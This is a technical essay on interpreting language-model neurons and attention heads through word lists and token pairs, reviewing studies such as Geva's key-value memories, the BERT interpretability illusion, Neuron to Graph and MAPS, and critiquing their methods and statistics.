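The way a paper computes its averages can affect which words rank highest. *TopK Language Models* (2025) defines a neuron's average activation for a token as the sum of its activations on that token divided by the size of the whole corpus. As printed, the formula favours frequent tokens. If every firing in the table had the same strength, "the" would lead again. Dividing by the token's own number of occurrences would avoid this.

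Voita and colleagues use a stricter rule. They call a neuron a token detector if it fires at least 95% of the time that one of a few tokens appears, and if those tokens account for at least 95% of its firings. The invented neuron doesn't qualify, because it fires on only 80% of the uses of "nurse", and "nurse", "hospital" and "clinic" together account for only 97 of its 200 firings. "Wexford" meets the first condition but accounts for far less than 95% of the firings. In OPT-66b, 5,351 neurons qualify, and most of them detect variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". A short word list almost completely describes when these neurons fire, at least in the text the researchers used.

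### How people named the patterns in 2020

In their study of feed-forward layers as key-value memories, Geva and colleagues had people read the text that most activated certain neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, for a total of 160 of the model's 65,536. For each one, they computed the activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training text. "I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". They kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations.

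For each neuron, one graduate student read the prefixes and looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The student described each pattern and classified it as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a shared topic. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and an average of 3.6 per neuron. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fit at least one pattern.

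The paper prints all 25 prefixes for a neuron in layer 5. Of these, 21 end in "press", and the student labelled four as related to the press or news. The "press" prefixes mention players who press buttons, a post-game press conference and a wrestling move, so the neuron seems to respond to the word in any sense. A list containing just "press" would be accurate, but a reader might well take it to mean journalism. Three prefixes fitted no pattern. Two of them end in "switched", but a pattern needs at least three prefixes.

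Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, where the prefixes often shared their last word. A neuron in the first layer fired on text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 upward, and a neuron in layer 16 fired on passages about television shows that had no ending in common. Geva and colleagues checked this difference without annotators by removing one token at a time from the top 50 prefixes of 1,600 neurons. Removing the last token changed the activation more than removing the first, but removing the last token had less effect in the upper layers. A list of the tokens at which a neuron fires is most useful in the lower layers, because in the upper layers the words that matter may be anywhere in the passage.

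The researchers argued that a pattern in three prefixes strongly indicates a connection to the neuron, because such a pattern would be unlikely in randomly drawn sentences. But the top prefixes for any direction in the model's internal space aren't drawn at random, and they may resemble each other simply because the model places similar texts close together. Testing this requires top passages for random directions, which the study didn't include.

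### One unit, three apparent concepts

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran that test in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They took 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random part of Wikipedia, and novels. They represented each sentence by the final vector, 768 numbers long, of the special token that BERT adds to the start. They call each coordinate of this vector a neuron, but it isn't a hidden unit of a feed-forward layer.

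Coordinate 221 of the same model appeared to have a different clear meaning in each of three datasets. Its top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, including one by Eric Clapton. Its top sentences from the question-answering passages described historical events and began with a date. In all the printed examples from the novels, a character takes something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each set of sentences on its own would have supported a confident label.

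The researchers then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a coordinate, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not whether it was a top set or a random one. Two annotators read each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets for coordinates, 82% of the 33 sets for random directions and 14% of the 29 random sets. On average, a coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

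A pattern in the top sentences is not evidence that a coordinate is special, because random directions produce patterns about as often. The samples are small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the study gives no confidence intervals, so a moderate difference between coordinates and random directions could have gone unnoticed. The study also didn't test feed-forward neurons, which are more likely to be individually meaningful, so it is unclear how far the result applies to them. But reading top examples is the same procedure for those neurons, so it needs the same comparison with random directions.

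Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three causes. The corpora occupy different regions of BERT's space, so the kinds of sentences farthest along a given direction differ between corpora. Similar sentences also cluster together, so those at the far end tend to share a topic even if the direction means nothing. Finally, some annotators see patterns more readily than others. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

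The researchers sorted the sentences of each corpus into five bands by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single corpus, it did so for 23% to 30% of the pairs of a coordinate and a word, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of the pairs showed this pattern in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so some coordinates do track certain words across the corpora. But most relationships found in one corpus did not hold in the other three.

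### Build on one corpus, test on another

The practical rule is to make the word list from one corpus and test it unchanged on another. Two numbers are enough for a first test. The first is how often the neuron fires on the listed words in the second corpus, compared with its overall rate. The second is the share of all its firings there that fall on listed words. If the first number is high and the second is low, the words are right but the list is incomplete.

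A correct word list can fail on a second corpus if its words rarely appear there, as when a list for a horse-racing neuron is tested on source code. We should therefore first check that the listed words occur in the second corpus. Even if they do, the corpus contains only what people happened to write, so we also need to test the neuron on newly written sentences.

A failure can also be due to chance in which passages were chosen. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had one language model label features from two other models, then had a language model score the labels in four ways. For the smaller model, the average score on one measure ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora, but the scores of individual features changed a great deal. On another measure, the ten best features on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than chance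 would predict. Both corpora are general web text, so a difference in topic probably doesn't explain this. Even two random draws from the same corpus gave top tens with no reliable overlap on three of the four measures.

These results are for features, not neurons, and each corpus had only 320,000 tokens, while Geva and colleagues searched more than 100 million. A larger corpus might give steadier results. It still makes sense to repeat the test on a second sample of the first corpus, because if the list fails there too, the problem is probably the sampling rather than the change of corpus.

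### Finding the words that matter

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, automate the step from passages to words. They start with the 20 passages that activate a neuron most, and process each one as follows:

1. Find the token with the highest activation and delete everything else. Then restore the preceding tokens one by one, from right to left, until the activation is at least half of its original value.
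2. Replace each remaining context token in turn with a meaningless padding token. The token's importance is 1 − (activation with padding ÷ original activation). If the activation falls from 8 to 2, the importance is 0.75.
3. Have a second language model, DistilBERT, suggest substitutes for each important token. Keep those that leave the activation at half its value or more.
4. Merge the results into a graph that shows each activating token with the context it requires.

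The importance formula is from an earlier paper, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which uses 0.75 as the threshold for an important token. *Neuron to Graph* prints the fraction upside down, so the formula doesn't match the paper's own description of it.

For one neuron in layer 4, the method found that the important context was "category: reptiles" together with an earlier "idae", the ending of family names such as Gekkonidae. Another neuron's graph had three unconnected parts, one each for a Dutch phrase, an English phrase and a Swedish phrase. A plain word list would have mixed the three, and someone might have looked for a relation between them.

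The graph also predicts where the neuron will fire, so the researchers could measure its accuracy. For every neuron in a six-layer model, they built a graph from ten of the 20 passages and tested it on the other ten. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. For comparison, they used a table that lists which tokens activated the neuron and ignores context, and another that also requires the preceding tokens to match. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high.

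| | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | F1, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, last layer | F1, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Tokens only | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Tokens with exact context | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The "tokens only" row is the closest to an ordinary word list. In the last layer it covers 81% of the firings, but four out of five of its predictions are wrong. Adding context improves precision in both the first and last layers, though most of the graph's predictions in the last layer are still wrong.

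These figures probably overstate how well the graph works. Every test passage is among the 20 that activate the neuron most, so the figures don't show how the graph does on ordinary text or on weaker activations. The model also uses SoLU, an activation function designed to make each neuron respond to one thing. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* applied an improved version of the method to features of GPT-2 small, building each graph from randomly chosen activations instead of the top ones. It found that the method took little compute but could capture only very simple patterns. Given this result, a 2026 review, *Understanding Large Language Models*, goes too far in concluding that the method works only for SoLU models.

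### Do single neurons encode words?

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* that single neurons don't encode words, which would make any word list a poor explanation. For each of 924 units in BERT, they used gradient ascent to find the input that activates it most, starting from a random input and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the activation. The input took the place of a single word but could be any mixture of word vectors. These optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5. The researchers then tried every word in BERT's vocabulary by itself, without context, and the best word for each unit produced an average of 1.28, about 3% as much.

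The optimised inputs were not close to any word either. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.124, lower than the similarity of 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit".

The 3% figure doesn't support the conclusion. A unit could have an activation of 1.3 on "Paris" and zero on every other word. If an artificial vector could drive that unit to 42, "Paris" would reach only 3% of the unit's maximum, yet it would perfectly describe the unit's behaviour on single words. To learn whether a unit encodes a word, we have to compare its activations on different words, and the average of its highest activations doesn't do that.

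Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that their optimised inputs may be adversarial, exploiting quirks of the model in regions that real text never reaches, so the ceiling itself is doubtful. Poerner and colleagues required their optimised inputs to consist of real words, and in the seven examples they print, the best corpus passage reached 70% to 86% of the optimised activation. Their model was much smaller and of an older type, and the examples are a selection, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But the gap between corpus text and optimised inputs clearly depends on which inputs the optimisation is allowed to use.

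The units also differ from the neurons that most word lists describe, because they are coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output, after the hidden neurons' contributions have been added together. We expect many hidden neurons to affect each coordinate, so a single word would probably describe it poorly. Testing words without context adds to the problem, because a unit that responds to "stop" only after "don't" would look weak when tested on either word alone.

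In a second experiment, the researchers optimised inputs for groups of units. When they chose 250 units that a given word activated strongly, the optimised input was closer to that word than to any other in 67% of cases. This fits the idea that BERT represents a word across many units, but it doesn't rule out single neurons that detect words. The researchers also concede that choosing the groups this way may seem circular.

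The token detectors in OPT-66b are direct evidence that such neurons exist, at least in that model. One of them fires on "school" and its variants, and its output vector promotes "girl", "boy" and "district" while suppressing "school" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors suppress the tokens that trigger them, so a list of the tokens such a neuron promotes would omit the word it detects. However, the 5,351 detectors are only roughly 0.2% of the model's about 2.4 million neurons.

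## Making word pairs, and what one neuron's pairs can express

Making word pairs from a neuron takes four steps:

1. Make a word list from the neuron's input vector. These are the sources.
2. Make a word list from its output vector. These are the targets.
3. Combine every source with every target.
4. Look for pairs that share a relation, and name the relation.

Two lists of 30 words make 900 pairs. The procedure runs no text through the model, so nobody has observed the model use most of these pairs. Suppose the lists contain 30 countries and their 30 capitals. Only 30 pairs match a country with its own capital, and the other 870 are mismatches like France → Cairo. Someone who prints only the 30 correct pairs will seem to have found a neuron that stores capitals, but that person matched them using their own knowledge of geography.

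### Every source gets the same targets

We can let the neuron do the matching by giving each pair a score. The score of source s and target t is the neuron's direct contribution to the logit of t when it fires on s:

score(s, t) = a(s) × b(t)

where a(s) is the activation on s, and b(t) is the static score of t. Here are the scores for an invented gated neuron, with activations and static scores in brackets:

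| | Paris (3) | Cairo (1) | Tokyo (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (4) | 12 | 4 | −8 |
| Egypt (2) | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| Japan (−1) | −3 | −1 | 2 |

Every row is a multiple of the same three numbers, 3, 1 and −2, so the table has rank one. Paris comes first for both France and Egypt, while Japan's negative activation reverses the order and puts Tokyo first. The highest-scoring pair, France → Paris, is correct, but the next, Egypt → Paris, is wrong, so the top pair alone could wrongly suggest that the neuron matches countries with their capitals.

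The same is true of every neuron, plain or gated, even if its activation on "France" changes from sentence to sentence.

### The limit on one-to-one relations

In MAPS, Elhelo and Geva's method for attention heads, the relation score is the share of a relation's pairs whose target is among the top k tokens promoted for its source. A single neuron's rank-one table limits how high this score can be.

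If n pairs all have different targets, a single neuron's relation score is at most 2k/n. Sources with positive activations all have the same top k tokens, the k with the highest static scores, and a pair counts only if its target is among its source's top k. Since no two pairs share a target, at most k of the pairs whose sources have positive activations can count. Sources with negative activations share a different list, the k tokens with the lowest static scores, which can add at most k more pairs. If every source has a positive activation, the limit is k/n.

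For 100 countries and their capitals with k = 10, a neuron can score at most 10/100 = 0.10, or 0.20 if negative activations count. To reach 0.20, all ten tokens at each end of its output list would have to be capitals, and their countries would have to produce activations of the right sign. This is unlikely, partly because variants of one word take up places in the list. The limit matters little when there are few pairs. For 15 pairs and k = 10, it is 0.67, and counting negative activations removes it.

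One neuron can link one class of words to another, such as countries to capitals, but it can't match each country to its own capital. It can encode a single pair by firing only on "France" and promoting "Paris", or two pairs if it uses both signs.

A neuron with a low relation score can still be useful for the relation. Suppose that after "The capital of Egypt is", the residual stream already promotes "Cairo" and "pyramids" about equally. A neuron that promotes every capital by the same amount would make "Cairo" the top prediction, and it would help with the other 99 countries in the same way. Removing it might damage all 100 answers. But the information that Egypt goes with Cairo would have come from elsewhere in the model.

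The limit applies only to the neuron's direct contribution. In principle, a neuron could have a slightly different activation for each country, and later layers could convert each value into a different capital. The mapping would then depend on those later layers, and the neuron's two word lists would not show it.

### Relations with shared targets

A neuron with positive activations can score no more than the share of pairs covered by the k most common targets, so its maximum score is higher when many sources share a target. Country to continent has only six or seven targets, so with k = 10 a neuron could score 1.0. Sources can also share a suffix as their target. For example, the OLMo-7B neuron that fires on "Egypt" promotes "ian", which also completes "Iranian" and "Brazilian".

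A high score on such a relation can be misleading. A neuron that promotes all the continents after any country would score 1.0 without distinguishing France from Egypt. Setting k = 1 removes most of this problem. If 28 of 100 countries are in Africa and no continent has more, a neuron that always promotes "Africa" first scores 0.28, and no neuron with only positive activations can score higher.

### Attention heads and groups of neurons

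An attention head can give different sources different targets. It moves information from one position to another by multiplying the residual stream at the earlier position by two matrices, called the value and output matrices. Dar and colleagues multiply these into a single matrix W_VO and place the embedding matrix E on both sides:

EᵀW_VO E

The result is a table with a score for every pair of tokens, which is about 2.5 billion scores per head for GPT-2 medium. Each score is the amount by which attending to the source token promotes the target token, before the head multiplies it by its attention weight on the source position.

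The rank of this table can be as high as the width of the head. GPT-2 medium's residual stream has 1,024 dimensions and each layer has 16 heads, so each head has a width of 64. Dar and colleagues show that W_VO is a sum of 64 rank-one matrices, each made from one column of the value matrix and one row of the output matrix. They call these vectors subheads and compare each column and row to a neuron's input and output vectors. A head resembles 64 neurons without a nonlinear function. Without that function, the same W_VO can be split into different sets of subheads, so a subhead's word lists are less trustworthy than the table for the whole head.

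Dar and colleagues computed the table for all 384 heads of GPT-2 medium, chose a few heads by hand and printed the 50 highest-scoring pairs for each. These pairs connected parts of words, words for different genders, places, spelling variants, parts of speech and words on a shared topic. Because they picked the heads by hand, the examples don't show how common such heads are. Fifty pairs are a tiny part of the table, and they may not include the best target for a given source.

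Two mistakes are easy to make with these tables. The first is forgetting to transpose the matrix, which can put the pairs in the order (output, input) and turn country → capital into capital → country. The second is confusing these tables with a head's other token-pair table, which is made from its query and key matrices and scores how strongly one token attends to another. A high score in that table doesn't mean that either token promotes the other.

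Groups of neurons escape the limit in the same way as heads. Their contributions add up, so the score of a pair becomes

score(s, t) = a₁(s) × b₁(t) + a₂(s) × b₂(t) + …

and the rank of the table can be as high as the number of neurons. Even two gated neurons could in theory hold all 100 capitals. Treat each capital's two static scores as a point, and space the 100 points evenly around a circle, with all other tokens close to the centre. Then give each country two activations that point in the same direction as its capital. The score of a pair depends on the cosine of the angle between country and capital, so each country's own capital comes first. But neighbouring capitals would be only 3.6 degrees apart, and the wrong one would score just 0.2% less than the right one. A little interference from other neurons would mix them up, so a reliable mapping needs more neurons.

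The other simple arrangement is one neuron per pair. Gerstner and Schütze list several neurons in an early layer of OLMo-7B that each seem to specialise in one place. One fires on "Italy" and has "Italy" and "Rome" among the words of both its input vectors. Another fires on "Massachusetts" and has "Massachusetts" and "Boston" on its gate and output vectors. These lists came from a quick inspection of neurons that fired strongly on particular names. They show that a neuron is associated with a place, but not that it retrieves the place's capital.

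### How input and output vectors relate in gated neurons

Gerstner and Schütze directly compared each neuron's input and output vectors by computing the cosines between its gate, "in" and output vectors. They did this for every neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. The computation needs no text and takes less than a minute per model.

They sort neurons into six classes by two of the cosines. The sign of the cosine between the gate and output vectors doesn't matter, because reversing both the in vector and the output vector flips that sign without changing the neuron's behaviour. The activation also changes sign, which cancels the reversal of the output vector. The shares below come from their counts for OLMo-7B, and the last column describes one neuron from each class.

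| Class | In and output cosine | Gate and output cosine, ignoring sign | Share of neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.07% | "review" promotes "review" |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% | "well" promotes "well" |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.24% | "again" suppresses "again", with exceptions |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% | "today" and "nowadays" promote "these" |
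| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 | 6.8% | "timing" and "dates" promote "when" |
| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | below 0.5 | 54.6% | "here" promotes "there" |

Two random directions in OLMo-7B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. A cosine of 0.5 is far higher, so the input and output sides of many neurons are clearly related. But a cosine of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the output vector's squared length, so such a neuron also adds a lot that its in vector doesn't detect.

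In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of all neurons write to a direction they also detect, rising to as much as 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between the input and output vectors is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add related concepts, such as Dublin when the residual stream contains Ireland, and that the later ones remove what isn't needed for the next prediction. They had not yet tested either idea by ablation.

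The example neurons show several ways that simply pairing word lists goes wrong. For the "review" neuron, the two lists contain much the same words, so the pairing gives "review" → "review". The neuron fires most strongly on the line break after a description of an e-book, where a review is likely to follow. The source word here is one the model was already about to predict, not one in the text at that point, and the neuron strengthens that prediction.

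The "these" neuron also responds to what the model is likely to predict next. When that is "today" or "nowadays", the neuron promotes "these", presumably because "these days" would fit too. The words in the pair "today" → "these" are alternatives for the same place in the sentence, though a person who saw only the pair might look for a relation in which the second word follows from the first. All six example neurons are in the last four layers, where neurons are most likely to respond to predictions. Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons they expected to be easy to interpret, so most others are probably less clear.

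Ignoring signs can also produce wrong pairs. One neuron has "institute" at the positive end of its gate vector and "natural" at the positive end of its output vector, which suggests the pair "institute" → "natural". But its in vector has words like "wildlife" at the positive end and "institute" at the negative end. When the model is predicting "institute", the gate is positive and the in vector's factor is negative, so the activation is negative and the neuron promotes words at the negative end of its output vector, including "inst". The correct pair is therefore "institute" → "inst". This happens after "Massachusetts", for example, where "Institute of Technology" is a likely continuation.

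When the gate is strongly positive, the top of the in list therefore pairs with the top of the output list, and the bottom with the bottom. A source must also satisfy the gate, so a better source list would rank tokens by the full activation computed for each token vector, with one list for each sign.

The two input vectors can be at right angles and still detect the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. The cosine between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is zero, but both have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). If (1, 1) represents "city", a neuron with these input vectors has a positive activation only when both detect a city, which makes it more selective. So a cosine near zero doesn't show that two word lists are unrelated. For example, the "here" and "there" neuron is in the orthogonal output class, but its words are an obvious pair.

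Sometimes a neuron's word lists are clear but it's hard to explain why it fires where it does. One neuron has "officials", "authorities" and "investigators" on its gate vector, "reportedly" and "allegedly" on the negative end of its in vector, and "police" and "court" on the negative end of its output vector. These words fit together well, and it would be easy to build a relation from them, but the neuron fires on "Philippines", and Gerstner and Schütze could not explain why.

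### Reader-writer coupling

A neuron's input and output vectors could each produce a sensible word list even if the two vectors were unrelated. To test whether training matches them, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) kept all the vectors of a layer but shuffled which output vector belonged to which neuron (*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*).

A neuron's writer is its output vector. Its reader is the direction in which a small change to the residual stream raises the activation fastest, averaged over a sample of text. For a plain neuron the reader is close to the input vector, while for a gated neuron it combines the gate and in vectors. The outer product of a neuron's writer and reader is a rank-one matrix, and the sum of these matrices over all neurons in a layer describes how the layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. A neuron's matrix is symmetric if its writer and reader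 point in the same or opposite directions, so matching readers and writers make the sum more symmetric.

Oh and colleagues trained plain-neuron models of 29, 124 and 405 million parameters and compared each with 999 shuffled versions. The matching was no different from the shuffles before training, but more symmetric than all of them afterwards. The input and output sides of a neuron therefore belong together, which is some support for pairing them. However, in the middle layers of the 405-million-parameter models, only about a third of the symmetry came from neurons matched with themselves. The rest came from pairs of neurons that each read what the other writes, which a word-pair analysis of single neurons would miss.

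In the three 405-million-parameter models, 83.2% of neurons have a writer that points away from the reader, at an angle of more than 90 degrees, compared with half before training. These neurons reduce the signal that made them fire. Oh and colleagues don't know why training favours this arrangement.

If two vectors pointed in exactly opposite directions, the top of one word list would be the bottom of the other. In real neurons, the lists overlap far less. Oh and colleagues projected readers and writers onto the vocabulary and compared the top 16 tokens of each reader with the bottom 16 of its writer. These lists shared a token in just under a quarter of neurons. The reader's top 16 and the writer's top 16 shared one in fewer than 1 in 35 neurons. So the angle between two vectors can't replace reading both lists, and the vectors may be related even if their lists share no words.

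A neuron's two lists can have little in common. One neuron fires on biology words such as "algae", "bacteria" and "hemoglobin", and its writer promotes "them", "the" and "a". Another fires on the first part of long words, such as "migr", and promotes "and", a comma and a hyphen. Pairing the first neuron's words gives "bacteria" → "the", which may correctly describe part of what the neuron does but is not a relation between meanings. Oh and colleagues were selecting for neurons that promote common words, and only these two of the 1,152 strongly coupled neurons they searched met that rule.

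Oh and colleagues then measured what all 294,912 neurons in the three larger models do, and had language models sort the results into groups. They counted a neuron as affecting the next word directly if it moved a logit by at least a quarter of the gap between the two highest logits. About 71% of neurons had little direct effect and mainly changed the input to later layers. About one in twelve fell into the group that directly changes the next word, and five in six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. They conclude that vocabulary projection describes only this small group.

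That conclusion depends on the threshold. Across all groups, 10.6% of neurons passed, but 16.8% would pass at a threshold of 0.20 and 7.0% at 0.30. A neuron below the threshold can still have an accurate output list, because many small pushes add up. But the measurements used each neuron's strongest firings, and the effect fades quickly at weaker ones. Of the neurons that passed, only 31% still did at the 99th percentile of their activations, and 1% at the median. For most neurons in these models, a pair such as France → Paris would describe a small direct effect that rarely matters by itself. It is unknown whether the same proportions hold in much larger models with gated neurons.

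The sign of a gated neuron's effect is also harder to determine. In the first layer of OLMo-1B, only 0.5% of neurons appear to oppose their input when judged by their weights alone, but 99.5% do when judged by the measured readers. The gate is slightly negative on most text, so Swish gives a small negative value, which reverses the neuron's effect. When Oh and colleagues left out the positions with a negative gate, the two methods agreed on 90% to 92% of neurons in the gated models. Gerstner and Schütze's class names, like word pairs, probably describe what a neuron does when its gate is strongly positive, and its usual weak effect may be the reverse.

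The words can change completely during training while the relation between the vectors stays the same. In OLMo-1B, one neuron's top reader words were "items" and "ought" after 4 billion tokens of training, and "Get" and "Find" after 3.1 trillion. Its top writer words changed from fragments to "Have" and "Find". Most neurons in the first strongly coupled groups kept opposing their readers throughout, even though the words they promoted at the start and the end had nothing in common. A word pair therefore applies only to one saved version of a model, and the neuron with the same number in an earlier or later version may connect different words.

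## Testing model components against a prepared set of word pairs

Someone who takes word pairs from a neuron and then looks for a relation will nearly always find one. A stricter approach is to choose the relation first, collect pairs that stand in it, and count how many of them the neuron or attention head reproduces. This takes seven steps:

1. Define the relation and its direction, such as country to capital.
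2. Collect pairs from somewhere other than the model under test.
3. Verify each pair.
4. Keep the pairs that the tokenizer allows, usually those in which both words are single tokens.
5. Compute the relation score of every component.
6. Set a threshold by running the same computation where there should be no relation to find.
7. Test the components that pass on pairs that played no part in choosing them.

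MAPS follows most of these steps. Elhelo and Geva applied it to 20 relations in six models: GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, two Pythia models and two Llama-3.1 models. They studied attention heads, but the same score works for a neuron. A single neuron's table has rank one, which limits its score on one-to-one relations.

### Preparing the pairs

The 20 relations include algorithmic ones (word to first letter), factual ones (country to capital), linguistic ones (verb to past tense) and two translation relations. Elhelo and Geva took capitals and official languages from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and generated the pairs of consecutive years with a script. They took other relations from an earlier dataset and had ChatGPT add more pairs. For several relations, including synonyms, homophones and compounds, all the pairs came from ChatGPT. The researchers checked ChatGPT's pairs by hand and also ran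 the synonyms, antonyms and homophones through a language-processing library.

For seven relations, including antonyms and past tenses, the prepared set keeps only one pair per source word. This makes the score easier to interpret, but a head gets no credit for promoting a different correct answer, such as "small" when the list pairs "big" with "little".

The researchers then dropped every pair in which either word took more than one token. They put a space before each word, which turns more words into single tokens, but still lost many pairs. For country to capital, this left 45 pairs for Llama-3.1, 43 for GPT-2 and Phi-2, and 32 for Pythia, less than a quarter of the world's countries in each case. They dropped a relation for a model if 30 or fewer pairs remained. The remaining words are more likely to be common ones, because tokenizers tend to give common words single tokens.

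### The relation score and its threshold

Elhelo and Geva compute the relation score from a head's token-pair table, which has one row per source word. If Paris ranks second in the row for France, Cairo seventh for Egypt and Tokyo fortieth for Japan, two of the three targets are in the top ten, so the score with k = 10 is 2/3. Because tokens are ranked within each row, an unusually long source-word vector doesn't raise the score. To test whether a head suppresses the targets, they check the k lowest-scoring tokens instead.

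They used k = 10 for most relations but 25 in the Llama models, whose vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens has more ways to write the same thing. For example, they list nine tokens for "Hello" in Llama-3.1, including "Bonjour" and "Hola", and four in GPT-2. For copying a word or a name, they used a stricter k of 1, or 3 in the Llama models. In five of the models, they also passed each source token through the first feed-forward layer before applying the head. They skipped this step for the larger Llama model because the results looked better without it, so the choice should be checked on new word pairs.

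A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. To test this threshold, the researchers replaced each head's matrix with a random one whose entries had the same mean and spread as the real matrices in its layer. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 random matrices reached the threshold for at least one relation, compared with 250 real heads. No random matrices reached it in the other five models.

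These random matrices test whether the token vectors alone could produce a high score. With 43 pairs, a head needs seven hits to pass. In a completely random ranking of GPT-2's vocabulary, a given target would reach the top ten about once in 5,000 tries, so seven hits would be practically impossible. The five matrices that passed probably did so because related words have similar vectors, which makes hits come in groups.

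But comparing a head with random matrices can't show whether it matches each country with its own capital. A head that promoted the same ten capitals after every country would score 10/43, or 23%, and pass. If the pairs were shuffled, so that France went with Cairo and Egypt with Tokyo, this head would still score 23%, while a head that matches countries with their capitals would lose most of its score. Elhelo and Geva report no such comparison. The best country-to-capital head in GPT-2 xl scores 98%, which no fixed list of ten could reach. In Llama-3.1 8B, however, k is 25, so a fixed list of capitals could in principle score 25/45, or 56%, which is more than the best head's 49%.

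### Comparing the scores with what the heads do

The table comes from the weights alone, so Elhelo and Geva compared it with the heads' behaviour on text. They gave the model prompts such as "This is a document about England", took each head's output at the last word, and checked whether "London" was among the top k tokens when that output was projected onto the vocabulary. This gave every head a second relation score, based on its output.

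In Llama-3.1 8B, when the researchers made the head attend only to the source word, the correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.44 for work to location ("chef" to "kitchen") to 0.95 for copying names. When they let it attend to the whole prompt, the correlation ranged from 0.36 for word to last letter to 0.95. Some correlations are low because even the best head scores low on the relation, which leaves little variation to correlate. The best work-to-location head in this model, for example, scores only 10%. Few heads implement any given relation, so a handful that score high on both measures can produce a strong correlation even if the two scores differ slightly for the other heads.

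A head's score on a prompt depends on the context because the head may not attend to the source word. One head in GPT-2 small has a name-copying score of 0.88 when computed from its weights. It scored 0.23 on the "This is a document about" prompt, but 0.92 on a prompt that began with two examples of copying a name.

The researchers also ran ablations. They set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads for a relation to zero at the last position of a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and measured the model's accuracy. They did the same with equally many random heads, averaged over five draws. Finally, they removed the relation's heads and tested the model on control tasks, which are other relations that it originally got right about as often. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

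| Relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads | Control tasks, before and after removing the relation's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Object to category | 75 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.90, 0.87 |
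| Copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |

Removing 75 random heads barely affects capitals, so the number of heads removed doesn't explain the damage from removing the chosen ones. The control tasks show that the chosen heads aren't important for everything the model does. The result for comparatives is less clear, because removing their heads also hurts the control tasks considerably.

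The effects were often smaller in the Llama models. In Llama-3.1 70B, removing 154 heads for noun to pronoun left accuracy at 0.98, and removing 133 for country to language reduced it from 0.96 to 0.90. Either the model doesn't depend on these heads for the task, or other parts of it can take over.

The ablations are better evidence for the ranking of the heads than for the 15% threshold. The researchers removed heads in order of score and could include any head that scored above zero. For country to capital in Pythia 12B, they removed 75 heads, although only 31 pass the threshold. The ablations and the correlations also reuse the word pairs that produced the scores.

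Elhelo and Geva also tested new pairs whose source words take several tokens. For 11 relations in GPT-2 xl and the two Pythia models, they compared the scores computed from the old pairs with the heads' outputs on the new ones. The correlation fell by no more than 0.05 or rose in 53 of 64 cases. This is the closest MAPS comes to a held-out test, and it suggests that the single-token rule didn't distort the results much.

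### Two rules, two sets of pairs

A prepared set covers only the relations that someone thought to include. To find others, Elhelo and Geva also extracted pairs from each head's table. Dar and colleagues took the highest scores in the whole table, whereas Elhelo and Geva first chose the 30 source tokens whose vectors the head lengthens by the largest factor, then took the top five targets for each.

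In GPT-2 xl, the two rules produced almost entirely different pairs. Their average Jaccard similarity (the number of shared pairs divided by the number of distinct pairs across the two sets) was 0.01. At that similarity, two sets of 150 pairs would share about three pairs.

The two sets can differ for two main reasons. First, tokens with long vectors tend to get the highest scores in the table, whereas the second rule divides by the source vector's length. Second, the highest scores can come from a few rows. If all 150 came from a single source word, the sets could share at most five pairs, because the second rule allows only five targets per source. Both sets are valid, but each shows a different part of what the head can do, so a relation that someone names after reading one set is a guess to test on a prepared set.

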